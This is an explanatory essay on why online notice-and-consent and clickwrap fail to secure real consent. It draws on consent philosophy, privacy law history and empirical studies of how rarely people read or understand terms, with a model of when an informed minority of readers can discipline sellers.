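# Why notice-and-consent fails when people cannot understand the terms

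## What notice-and-consent is and what consent is meant to do

Notice-and-consent is the practice of treating a person as bound by terms because another party disclosed them and the person agreed or just carried on. Companies rely on it for software, websites and apps, often through clickwrap, where a user accepts terms by clicking a button or ticking a box. Privacy lawyers in the United States call their version notice-and-choice. Doctors and medical researchers follow a related but stricter standard called informed consent, which requires voluntary agreement by a competent person who has been given the relevant facts and, on the usual view, understands them.

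A woman installs a weather app and taps "I agree" without opening the linked terms of use or privacy policy. Suppose the policy lets the company record her location every few minutes and sell the records to advertisers. The company was technically able to do this before she tapped, so if the tap changed anything, it changed what the company may do. Tracking her would have wronged her before the tap but supposedly no longer does. The question is whether she can give that permission while knowing so little about what she is agreeing to.

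### A permission under a description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the basic form of consent as person A agreeing to B's doing something to A, under a certain description of what B does. A man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam has not consented to the same touch for another purpose. In the weather app case, the woman and the company probably have different descriptions in mind. If she thought about it at all, she was permitting whatever the app needs to show her the weather, while the company's policy describes selling location records.

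In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compared consent to promising. People create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting, in both cases through an act of will. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), borrows Hurd's phrase "moral magic" and some of her examples, writing that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Consent is valid when it releases another person from a duty, so that an otherwise wrong act becomes permissible.

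Philosophers disagree about what consent does. Hurd (2024) distinguishes eight accounts in *The Normative Force of Consent*. On two of them, consent only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, consent removes the other party's obligation. This difference matters in practice for clickwrap. If a court holds that the woman's tap binds her, it establishes that she cannot sue, but not whether the tracking wronged her.

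Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, treats consent as a mental state rather than outward behavior, so a signature or a click is only evidence of consent. Hurd discusses *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm without realizing she was about to get an injection. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated her rights, because she had not chosen an injection, but that his reasonable mistake excuses him from blame. A company whose user taps "agree" without understanding the terms is at best in the doctor's position. It is probably in a worse one, because the doctor had no good reason to doubt her consent, whereas a website can easily check whether a visitor ever opened the privacy notice. Solove points out that US privacy law does not require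 anyone to check.

Writers on consent usually list three conditions of validity:

- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision. Hurd gives youth and insanity as things that can strip consent of its moral force.
- Voluntariness: nobody forces the decision. Most philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents. A take-it-or-leave-it app seldom coerces anyone in that sense, though Solove, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, argues that staying out of commercial and social life can cost so much that the choice is hardly free.
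- Information: the person has the relevant facts. Whether she must also understand them is in dispute.

Scholars disagree about what to call an agreement that fails one of these conditions. The legal scholar Peter Westen, whose book Hurd reviewed in 2005, holds that someone who submits at knifepoint gives "factual" consent that falls short of legal consent. Hurd answers that coerced consent is no consent at all. One advantage of Westen's terminology for clickwrap is that it allows for an agreement that exists but licenses very little. Solove's proposal, murky consent, treats agreements this way, so doubtful consent would give a company only a weak and conditional license.

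The conditions also come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that a busy nurse who notices that a patient knows almost nothing about blood draws does not, intuitively, owe her a long explanation of the remote risks of a sterile needle. A defender of clickwrap could say that most taps on "I agree" carry similarly little risk. That argument seems right where the stakes are small and both sides know it, but it fits the weather app poorly because the woman has no idea what the stakes are.

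### What consent is for

How much a person needs to understand depends on why anyone asks for her consent. The same entry reviews seven rationales for consent, which require quite different levels of understanding.

The simplest purpose of consent is to protect people. Patients usually care more about their own good than a doctor does, and they know more about their own non-medical interests, so letting them refuse should protect them from harm. This works only if they can judge the risk. In studies of anonymized health records, the main danger is a security breach. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, so consent may protect nobody, and legal and technical safeguards would do more. The sale of location records seems much more like these studies than like surgery.

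A second rationale is autonomy, the idea that people should act on plans they have chosen for themselves. This requires a good understanding of the facts, since a choice based on a false picture of them is hardly the chooser's own plan. But autonomy does not explain why doctors may not force a safe and useful operation on a competent patient who refuses it because of a simple misunderstanding. A refusal has force even when it is uninformed, so the woman with the app could have declined without reading the terms, but consent seems to require more understanding.

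Self-ownership is the rationale for consent closest to commerce. On this view, a person owns her body, so others need her permission to touch it, just as they need a landowner's permission to enter her land. Much of the appeal of notice-and-consent may come from treating personal data as property in the same way. But owners seldom have a right to explanations. Self-ownership therefore explains why a doctor must ask for permission, but not why the doctor must also disclose the risks and make sure the patient understands them.

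Other writers see consent procedures as a way to prevent deceit, coercion and exploitation. Honest disclosure mostly achieves this, however much the listener understands. But if a doctor gives an excellent explanation and then finds that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor ought to make some effort to explain again. Preventing abuse cannot be the reason, because nobody has abused anyone. Another view starts from the fact that doctors know more than patients. On this view, consent and a right to withdraw keep patients from falling under their doctors' arbitrary control.

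### Where the two models came from

Commercial notice-and-choice began as self-regulation in the late 1990s, when US companies voluntarily started posting privacy notices on their websites. Visitors could read them and decide whether to stay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed the approach in a 1998 report to Congress, *Privacy Online*. In it, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues called notice "the most fundamental principle", reasoning that choice, access to one's data and redress mean little to someone who does not know a company's policy. They wrote that choice was easy to provide online, since visitors could exercise it by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

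Their standard for notice was stricter than the practice that grew out of it. A notice was supposed to identify who was collecting the data, how it would be used and who would receive it, and to be "unavoidable and understandable". FTC staff surveyed 1,402 commercial sites in March 1998 and found that more than 85 percent collected personal information. In the general sample, only 14 percent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Notices soon became much more common. The FTC reported in 1999 that a survey by Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown, had found that 65.7 percent of sites posted some kind of statement, but only 12 percent of the data-collecting sites in the sample covered all four of notice, choice, access and security. The FTC (2000) then asked Congress to require those four practices by law.

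Congress had already written notice-and-choice into banking law with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The section it added to the U.S. Code, *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information*, bars a financial institution from sharing a customer's nonpublic information with an outside firm unless the customer has received notice and a chance to opt out. There are exceptions, including one for firms that market the bank's own products. Solove cites one survey in which 0.5 percent of bank customers had opted out. Because silence counts as agreement under an opt-out rule, the law treats the other 99.5 percent as having consented. By 2023, about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws, all built mainly on notice and opting out.

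The FTC gave the notices some force by treating a broken privacy promise as a deceptive trade practice. This makes companies keep their promises, but it does little about a company that promises almost nothing.

The European Union has stricter rules, which require what Solove calls express consent. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must signal it by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for handling personal data; another is the performance of a contract. Solove thinks the European approach is far better than the American one but still inadequate, because a deliberate click is no better evidence of what the person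 understood.

Informed consent originates in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The Code makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and calls for enough "knowledge and comprehension" to reach an enlightened decision. For ordinary treatment, the D.C. Circuit held in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) that a physician must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The patient, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, had not been told before spinal surgery of a risk of paralysis that his surgeon put at about one percent, and years later he still walked on crutches. For research, a national commission's *Belmont Report* of 1979 divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and holds investigators responsible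 for ensuring that subjects have understood.

Medicine never settled on one standard for how well people must understand what they are told. A footnote in *Canterbury* states that a physician who makes a reasonable effort to inform a patient has done his duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the physician, does not fully understand. The Belmont Report calls for investigators to check understanding, sometimes with oral or written tests, and online commerce has no similar check.

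### From notice to authorization

If the woman's tap is to permit the tracking in the way the model supposes, a series of things has to happen.

1. Notice: the company discloses its terms where she can find them.
2. Reading: she opens them and gets to the end.
3. Understanding: she grasps what the words mean, for instance that "partners" includes advertisers.
4. Foresight: she sees what is likely to follow for her, such as a buyer working out from her movements which clinic she visits.
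5. Choice: she weighs this against the alternatives, with a real option of refusing.
6. Authorization: by agreeing she gives the company a permission that it lacked before.

The company can prove that it posted the terms and that she tapped. The law infers the rest or does without it.

Notice and reading matter mainly because they help people understand the terms and foresee the consequences. A patient who is a specialist in her own disease can do without the disclosure, because she already knows the information in it. Notice can even hinder understanding, because a form that lists every serious risk may grow too long for anyone to take in. Disclosure also lets outsiders hold a company or a hospital to account, and the FTC's cases over broken promises depend on it. But that benefit comes from publishing the terms, and would exist even if no customer agreed to them.

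The chain can break at understanding or foresight for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes the terms are easy to read and the person skips them. If the weather app had shown two plain sentences about selling location records, the woman could have read them in ten seconds. If she had still agreed without reading them, there would be some reason to hold her to it, and some philosophers think others owe her only a fair opportunity to understand.

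In other cases she could understand the terms, but only with more effort than anyone would make. She might get through one app's policy with a lawyer and a free weekend, but the next app has its own policy. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year, so it is hard to call her negligent for not doing it. Shorter notices or a competent helper might solve this problem, though Solove warns that short privacy notices tend to be too vague to inform anyone.

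Sometimes people cannot understand the consequences of consenting, however much time and effort they spend and however plainly the terms are worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions medical risks too complicated to explain effectively, and "transformative experiences", which change what people know or value so deeply that they cannot grasp them in advance. Solove similarly claims that even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with data.

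This kind of incapacity differs from the ignorance that everyone shares about a new drug. Bioethicists generally accept that a volunteer can give informed consent to a trial whose side effects science has not yet discovered, and the D.C. Circuit noted that a physician cannot disclose a risk he is unaware of. In these cases, neither doctor nor patient knows the risk. But in a deal with a highly capable AI system, the system or the company running it could foresee consequences that the other person could not understand even if they were explained patiently and honestly.

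## Why almost nobody reads the terms

Most people who accept terms online have never opened them, so notice-and-consent usually fails at the reading stage. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, which sets out what a buyer may do with the software. Most of those who opened it read only a small part.

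### How much people read

An earlier working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), which covered 45,091 households and 66 companies, describes the method in detail. The households had agreed to install a program that recorded every web page they visited and how long they stayed on it. The researchers counted a visit as shopping if the person looked at two or more pages of a company's site, then repeated the count with stricter definitions. They counted a license as opened if it stayed on the screen for at least one second.

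Under the loosest definition of shopping, people opened the license in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers (about 0.05 percent). Over the whole month, 6 of the 3,534 visitors who started to check out (0.17 percent) had opened it. The median time on the license page was 29 seconds, but the average license ran to 2,277 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

These were real shoppers, and nobody had drawn their attention to the license. But the data come from January 2007, and the working paper left out companies that used clickwrap, which makes buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so it measured how often people follow an optional link. Clickwrap at least puts the terms or a link to them in front of every buyer.

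Few people seem to read the terms even when a site displays them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. The students could accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74 percent did. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent of the students missed this and another planted clause about sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency.

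*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, using a clause that demanded a kidney instead of a child. Of the participants, 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4 percent agreed to the terms of service. When asked about their concerns, only four people mentioned the kidney. The researchers infer that the other 496 probably did not notice the clause, but this seems too strong. Eighty-three people refused the terms, and some of them may have seen the clause without mentioning it. Others may have seen it and taken it for a joke. The timings are better evidence that people did not read the terms, since 72 percent of participants spent a minute or less on 4,741 words.

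People also overstate how much they read. In the same survey, older adults recalled spending more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they signed up. The minority of them who opened NameDrop's policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it. Surveys that rely on memory therefore probably understate the problem. Even so, when respondents in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) rated how often they accept terms before reading them, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the average was 7.06.

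The most recent experiment, by Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), gave similar results. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, they showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a learning app for young children. The parents had to scroll to the end before they could continue. Those who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, long enough to read about 40 words at an ordinary pace. The median rose to 55 seconds in a version that highlighted the key terms, split the policy into six pages and kept each page on screen for at least five seconds. Afterwards, only 13 of the 293 parents disagreed that they had fully read the policy.

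People seem to read more when the text is short and already in front of them. In a 2013 experiment by Nili Steinfeld, described by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, almost 80 percent of the participants who got a checkbox and a link never opened the policy. Participants who saw its 451 words on the page spent close to a minute on them. Few real policies are that short, and people who open a long one tend to scan the headings for parts that concern them. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) gives the example of a section headed "Your California Privacy Rights". A reader in Ohio will probably skip it, even if it contains the only clear description of what the company does with everyone's data.

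### How long it would take to read everything

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) is the source of the familiar estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take more than 200 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor took a typical length of 2,514 words from the policies of 75 popular websites and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gives about ten minutes per policy. They used Nielsen's audience data to estimate that an American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year. Reading one policy for each would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

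Their conclusion gives 201 hours instead, which looks like a mistake. They value the time at $3,534 a year, using $35.86 an hour for time at work and $4.48 for leisure, and that total only works with 244 hours. Later writers have cited other figures from the paper. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a research survey, repeats 181 hours, the bottom of McDonald and Cranor's range.

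The weak point is the number of websites. McDonald and Cranor added sites visited at home to sites visited at work and got 171 a month, but Nielsen's own average per person was 105, probably because many people went online in only one of the two places. To get a yearly figure, they multiplied by twelve and subtracted roughly 30 percent for repeat visits. They based that reduction on how often people returned to a site from one week to the next, but the overlap over a whole year is probably larger. The table shows how much these choices change the result.

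| Assumption | Policies a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Cranor's central estimate | 1,462 | 10 | 244 |
| 105 sites a month, same yearly adjustment | 898 | 10 | 150 |
| The same 105 sites all year | 105 | 10 | 17.5 |
| The same 105 sites, 6,000 words each | 105 | 24 | 42 |

The last row uses a figure from *Designing for Understanding* (2026), which reports that the terms of social media services average over 6,000 words. All four rows assume that people read each document once a year and never compare companies' terms. McDonald and Cranor thought that comparison shopping might double the reading time. So 244 hours a year is too uncertain to quote as fact, but even the lowest figure amounts to two working days.

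### Why skipping the terms is usually rational

Reading is worth a customer's time only if

(chance of a harmful term) × (loss it would cause) × (chance that reading changes her choice) > cost of reading.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the weather app's terms contain something that would eventually cost the woman $100, and a 10 percent chance that she would give up the app if she found it. Reading the terms is then worth 0.05 × $100 × 0.10, or 50 cents. Ten minutes of her leisure is worth about 75 cents at McDonald and Cranor's rate, so she is better off skipping them. For a mortgage, a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 loss and a 30 percent chance that she would walk away if she found it would make reading worth $300, enough to justify many hours of it. These numbers are invented, apart from the hourly rate, but they show why the same person may sensibly study a loan agreement and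 ignore an app's terms.

Reading the terms helps a user only if it could change her choice. If every weather app has much the same terms, or her employer requires this one, reading is worth almost nothing, however large the possible loss. An AI reader could cut the reading time to a few seconds, but it would not give her an alternative. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, parents who were free to consent did so at almost the same rate whether they had passed a short quiz on the policy (96.9 percent) or failed it (97.3 percent). Their decision was hypothetical, so they had little reason to refuse, but knowing the terms seems to have made no difference.

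People's own explanations fit this account fairly well. Plaut and Bartlett surveyed 182 undergraduates for *Blind Consent?* (2011), and about four in five were non-readers. The most common reasons for not reading were that the agreements are too long, all the same, or unimportant or irrelevant, that there is no choice but to agree, and that sellers are generally reputable. In a second study, on a simulated music website, a shorter agreement led more people to read it and more people to reject it. This suggests that many non-readers are put off by the time and effort of reading, and that some would refuse if they knew the terms. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason for suspicion.

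Judging whether terms are worth reading requires knowing how common harmful ones are, and people who don't read them have to guess. Someone who believes that all agreements are alike can find out she is wrong only by reading some. So skipping the terms is rational given what people believe, but those beliefs may be badly wrong. Still, it is hard to see what else an ordinary customer should do, since missing one absurd clause does not make it a mistake to skip hundreds of routine agreements.

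American contract law places a duty to read on customers, which means it holds them to terms they could have read. Snyder and Mirabito (2019), in *Boilerplate*, call non-reading "entirely rational" and say the law protects an "opportunity to ignore" the terms. They compare two drivers who sued Uber, neither of whom had read or understood its terms. One, in Cleveland, had himself clicked the link to join, and the court held him to the terms. The other, in Chicago, had given his password to an Uber representative who clicked for him, and he won.

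### What sellers offer when reading is costly

Katz (1990), in *Your Terms or Mine?*, modeled the bargaining between buyer and seller and concluded that the duty to read does little to encourage reading. Lawyers often defend the duty as an incentive, though, arguing that careful buyers will look at the terms if they are bound by them whether or not they read them.

In Katz's model, the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer can spend time reading the terms before deciding. If she reads them, she has already spent that time when she decides, so the seller only has to offer terms just good enough for an informed buyer to accept. The deal leaves her with no gain to make up for the time. A buyer who foresees this will not read, and a seller who knows she will not read has no reason to offer anything better than the worst terms a court will enforce.

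A buyer who expects bad terms isn't fooled, because she pays less, but both she and the seller still lose. Suppose a program is worth $50 to her with a decent warranty and $40 without one, and the warranty costs the seller $3 to provide. Including it would leave them $7 better off in total. But she can't easily check whether a warranty is any good, so she will pay only $40, and the seller leaves it out. Real buyers are often more trusting and may pay the full $50 for a program with no warranty.

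Competition does not automatically solve the problem. *Duty to Read vs Duty to Disclose Fine Print* (D'Agostino, De Benedetto and Sobbrio, 2023) compares a monopoly with a perfectly competitive market. In both, when the buyer has the duty to read, sellers disclose their terms only if disclosing them costs less than reading them.

### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

The best-known reply, made by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde in 1979, is that an informed minority of buyers can protect the rest. Sellers use one form for everybody and cannot tell who has read it. If bad terms drive away enough readers, the lost sales cost a seller more than the bad terms save, so competition pushes sellers to offer good terms to all their customers.

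Courts have used the argument too. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a ban on commercial use that came with a packaged database, writing that "Competition among vendors, not judicial revision of a package's contents", protects consumers. If this is right, it is a good reason to enforce terms that most buyers have not read, but a much weaker reason to say that those buyers consented to them. The woman with the weather app would get decent terms because other customers were careful, but she would know no more about the terms than before.

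A simple model, much cruder than Schwartz and Wilde's and meant only as an illustration, shows how many readers it takes. Let a be the share of buyers who read the terms and leave if they are bad, m the seller's margin on each sale with good terms, and s the amount that a bad term saves the seller per sale. With good terms, the seller earns m from every buyer. With bad terms, it earns m + s, but only from the share 1 − a who stay. Good terms pay when

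m ≥ (1 − a)(m + s), which means a ≥ s/(m + s).

If a seller earns $20 a sale under good terms and bad terms would save it another $1, the bad terms are less profitable only when more than 1/21 of buyers, or about 4.8 percent, read them and leave. If only 0.2 percent read, the top of the range that Bakos and colleagues found, the seller loses 20 of 10,000 buyers and earns $21 from each of the other 9,980. That comes to $209,580, compared with $200,000 under good terms. At that rate of reading, the fear of losing readers deters only bad terms that save the seller less than about 4 cents a sale.

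McDonald and Cranor report that a full record of someone's web browsing sold for about 40 cents a month in 2007, or $4.80 a year. If a company with a $20 margin per customer could sell these records for a year, it would be deterred only if about 19 percent of its customers read the terms and left. For a free app that earns $1 per user from advertising, the threshold rises to 83 percent. A small group of careful readers therefore has almost no influence over a company whose main business is selling data.

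Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation in their working paper. They used technical support as an example of a valuable term and estimated that it costs roughly 20 percent of the software's price. On a $100 program that costs almost nothing to copy, the seller makes $80 with support included and saves $20 by dropping it, so the formula gives a threshold of 20 percent. They estimated that about 0.1 percent of shoppers read the license, which is 1/200 of that threshold. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, about a third of buyers had to be informed.

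The simple model assumes that every reader who finds a bad term leaves. If only half of them do, deterring the seller takes twice as many readers. The model also assumes that readers want what other shoppers want, although readers in Bakos and colleagues' data were older and richer than other shoppers. It ignores the possibility that a seller might keep harsh terms on paper and waive them for customers who complain. It also ignores that a harsh term may benefit everyone if competition brings the price down, as when the term saves the seller $1 on each sale and costs the buyer 50 cents.

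These figures leave out one factor that favors the informed minority, which is that readers might warn other people. To raise the share from 0.2 percent to 4.8 percent, each reader would have to persuade about 23 other buyers. That seems like a lot of people to reach by talking to friends, but very few for a newspaper article or a popular blog.

Schwartz later relied less on people reading the terms. *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), which he wrote with Ian Ayres, abandons the duty to read as unworkable and proposes that sellers put unexpected, unfavorable terms in a standard warning box.

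### Reputation, reviews and regulators

Some evidence suggests that something restrains sellers, even though few people read their terms. Bakos and colleagues cite Marotta-Wurgler's analysis of 647 software licenses, almost all of which favored the seller more than the default rules of contract law did. But not all of them gave buyers only the legal minimum, and about three quarters of the companies promised free support, most often for a year. Defenders of the market can credit the people who do read the licenses, but there are so few of them that they can hardly be the cause. Companies' concern for their reputations is a more plausible explanation.

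Sometimes one person who reads the terms can alert many others. Plaut and Bartlett describe how Facebook changed its terms to keep a license over material that users had deleted. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed until a consumer blog publicized the change, after which more than 38,000 users joined a protest group. But Facebook was famous, so a blogger had good reason to look at its terms. Far fewer people will read the terms of an obscure weather app.

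Shoppers do not seem to learn about terms from reviews, either. Bakos and colleagues checked whether people in their sample had visited any of 25 popular sites with consumer advice or technology news. About 16 percent of the shoppers had visited at least one during the month. Yet in 148,552 shopping sessions, only three people opened a page about license terms, and one of those pages was about a mock license.

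Reputation works best for things that customers notice. A buyer who calls for support and gets none knows that the company let her down, and she can tell others. Economists use the term "credence attributes" for qualities that people cannot judge even after using a product. McDonald and Cranor give the nutrition content of food as an example, and much of what a company does with personal data seems to belong in this category. If an insurer raises the woman's premium because of where she has been, she will probably never connect the increase with the app.

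Fine print can also weaken the complaints that reputation depends on. The license for McAfee's antivirus software once banned customers from publishing reviews without the company's permission, and became the subject of a 2003 court case. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (2019) reports that when a seller has lied to buyers, fine print discourages them from suing, complaining or telling other people, even if the contract contradicts what the seller told them.

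It makes far more sense for regulators to read one policy on behalf of millions of people than to ask each of them to read it. But the FTC bases its privacy cases mostly on broken promises, so they hardly apply to a weather app whose maker openly discloses in its policy that it may sell location records.

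## Why reading the terms does not tell people what will happen

Suppose the woman with the weather app spends an evening reading all of the terms of use and the privacy policy. Suppose also that no manipulative consent banner pressures her to accept, which would be a separate problem because it would make her consent less voluntary. She still has to understand the words and then foresee what they will mean for her. Regulators and researchers have worked for decades to make the words easier to understand, with modest results, and easier words do little to help her foresee the consequences.

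### Attempts to write clearer notices

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, ran an online survey about risky sexual behavior and randomly varied its privacy disclosure. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the survey purported to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, and the researchers wrote six versions of the disclosure, from one that followed every recommended practice (clear titles, concrete examples, active language, a readable font) to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen. The policy was alarming, since the researchers would sell the answers, give them to insurance companies and not lock them up.

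Simplifying the disclosure had little or no effect on how well respondents understood it, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had. Respondents were pleased with the policy, and those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandated disclosure fails, so the two researchers circulated a draft with their predictions before they had any data. It seems more likely that many respondents barely looked at the simple notice than that they were unable to follow it. If so, the experiment mainly shows that good drafting doesn't help people who aren't paying attention.

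For *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave each of 749 internet users one privacy policy in late 2008, with the company's name changed to "Acme". They asked multiple-choice questions about the policy, which gave people a reason to search the text. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 33 percent of the time.

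| Question | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 91% | 2.3 minutes |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 61% | 4.7 minutes |
| May the company share your email address with a marketer? | 60% | 5.3 minutes |
| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 46% | 6.7 minutes |

The cookie question was easy because people could scan for the word "cookie", even if they didn't know what a cookie was. The email question required an inference. One company wrote that it might give contact information to "trusted third parties" who would send information about products, so readers had to work out that contact information includes an email address and that the information about products is advertising. For telemarketing, people often had to combine statements from several parts of the policy.

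The researchers also compared ordinary policies with two standardized formats. A layered notice puts a one-screen summary before the full policy, and Privacy Finder generated short, uniform statements from a machine-readable version of the policy. On the telemarketing question, 39 percent of people with an ordinary policy answered correctly, compared with 61 percent with Privacy Finder and 28 percent with a layered notice. People with a layered notice did worse than if they had guessed, apparently because those who didn't find the answer in the summary rarely went on to the full text. Yet participants rated layered notices the easiest to understand.

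A higher readability score did not help much either. On the question about sharing email addresses, people did slightly better with the policy that scored as hardest to read (64 percent) than with the one that scored as easiest (55 percent). The comparison is not quite fair, because the correct answer was "yes" for the hard policy and "no" for the easy one, and it is usually harder to confirm that a text does not permit something. McDonald and colleagues suspected that all six policies were too difficult for the differences between them to matter.

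### What a legal duty of clarity achieved

Since 2018, the GDPR has required companies to describe their use of personal data in "clear and plain language". *Consumers Can't Understand the Online Contracts They "Agree" To. Now What?*, a guest post by the legal scholar Shmuel Becher, describes his study with Uri Benoliel of more than 200 privacy policies in the EU after the law came into force. They found the average policy took almost 13 years of education to understand, although the recommended level for consumer material is eighth grade. About 97 percent were harder than recommended.

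For a comparison of policies before and after the GDPR, the best evidence comes from Germany. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, collected the policies of 75,683 German firms from 2014 to 2021. They scored each one with a German version of the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

score = 180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word).

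On this readability scale, scores below 50 count as difficult, and a text with 20-word sentences and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37. The average was 36.44 before the GDPR took effect and 3 to 4 percent lower afterward. The researchers repeated the test with 33 readability measures and found a decline on 22 of them. The German text of the GDPR itself scores 8.83.

Readability fell slightly. Three to four percent of 36.44 is between 1.1 and 1.5 points, and adding one word to every sentence lowers the score by a full point. The increase in length matters far more. Policies became two to three times as long because the same law that required plain language also required many more disclosures. Gambato and colleagues found that readability fell less in states whose data protection authorities had more money and staff, so enforcement probably helps. But even if regulators insist on shorter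 sentences, people still have a much longer document to read.

Privacy policies have become harder to read over time. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) reports that the average Flesch readability score of the English-language policies in its collection fell from 37 in 2001 to 34 in 2011 and 31 in 2021, about the level of the *Harvard Law Review*. Over the same period, policies described more use of location data and more sharing with unnamed third parties, so they may have become harder to read partly because companies had more to explain.

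### The transparency paradox

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that redrafting notices cannot solve this problem. A notice that covers every flow of data, with all the conditions and exceptions, is too long and complicated for people to understand. A short one in plain language leaves out the details that should decide whether people consent, such as who the business partners are, what they have promised and how they will process the data. Nissenbaum calls this the transparency paradox. Notice-and-consent needs both a clear text and a clear account of the practice, but the two conflict "in all but rare instances".

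Nissenbaum's example is advertising based on people's browsing. A full account of who collects the data, where it goes and how each recipient uses it would be so complicated that perhaps only a handful of experts could put it together, and the owner of the website showing the ads probably could not. Even a complete account would soon be out of date, because new firms enter the business and existing ones sign new contracts with each other.

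Nissenbaum considers the objection that patients agree to surgery without understanding all the details, yet few people conclude that their consent is worthless. She answers that patients rely much less on the consent form than on physicians' training, licensing boards, professional codes, and a system that is supposed to care about their well-being. A website visitor has few such assurances, so she has to rely on the terms she agreed to.

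The paradox is weaker where the practice is simple. "We sell your location history to advertisers" takes seven words, and it would tell the woman more than most policies do. Short notices like this could work for a company with one surprising practice, but they are less useful for a company with forty, because someone has to choose which practices to mention. *Bolder Is Better*, an experimental study of concise notices, points out that highlighting unexpected or risky practices is in users' interest but not necessarily in companies'. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues that none of the proposed labels, icons and short forms has replaced a full description of what an organization does with data.

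### The best case for better notices

The strongest evidence that clear writing helps comes from an experiment that rewarded careful reading. In *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to accept or reject privacy policies for 36 hypothetical apps. Each screen began with a list of five "red flags", practices to avoid in that round, such as the use of GPS location. Participants started each round with 50 coins and a stake of 0, 5 or 50 coins. They won the stake if they accepted a policy with two or fewer red flags, lost it if they accepted one with three or more, and kept their 50 coins if they rejected the policy. Their coins from one randomly chosen round set their chance of winning $8.

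The researchers varied the wording (succinct or long and legalistic) and the content (only the five relevant practices, or those five plus ten irrelevant ones). People made the best decisions with succinct policies that contained nothing irrelevant. Adding the ten irrelevant practices harmed decisions more than legalistic wording did, which supports Nissenbaum's view that full disclosure has a drawback even when each sentence is clear. A readability score would not reflect this effect because it doesn't measure a policy's total length.

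Irrelevant items made people reject more good policies, while wordiness made them accept more bad ones. A company that wants users to agree to unfavorable terms therefore has a reason to write at length. Raising the stakes did little to reduce the number of bad policies people accepted, so users with a lot to lose may not be much better at spotting unfavorable terms.

But Bucher and colleagues told their participants which practices were harmful and put a price on the harm. Real users have neither piece of information. The woman with the weather app has to decide for herself whether sharing with "analytics partners" is a red flag, and nobody can tell her whether it will have no effect on her or lose her a job. The experiment shows that clear notices help people apply a standard they already have, but it doesn't show how they could arrive at one.

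Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, agrees that online consent has failed but thinks critics have wrongly rejected notice along with it. Consent requires deep understanding because people who consent usually waive rights and take on responsibility for the outcome, but other uses of information require much less. For example, if Dropbox warned its users that it sent their documents to an outside firm, they might be surprised and press for an explanation without understanding the whole arrangement. Susser proposes that the law first rule out the most harmful practices, and that notices then help people navigate the rest.

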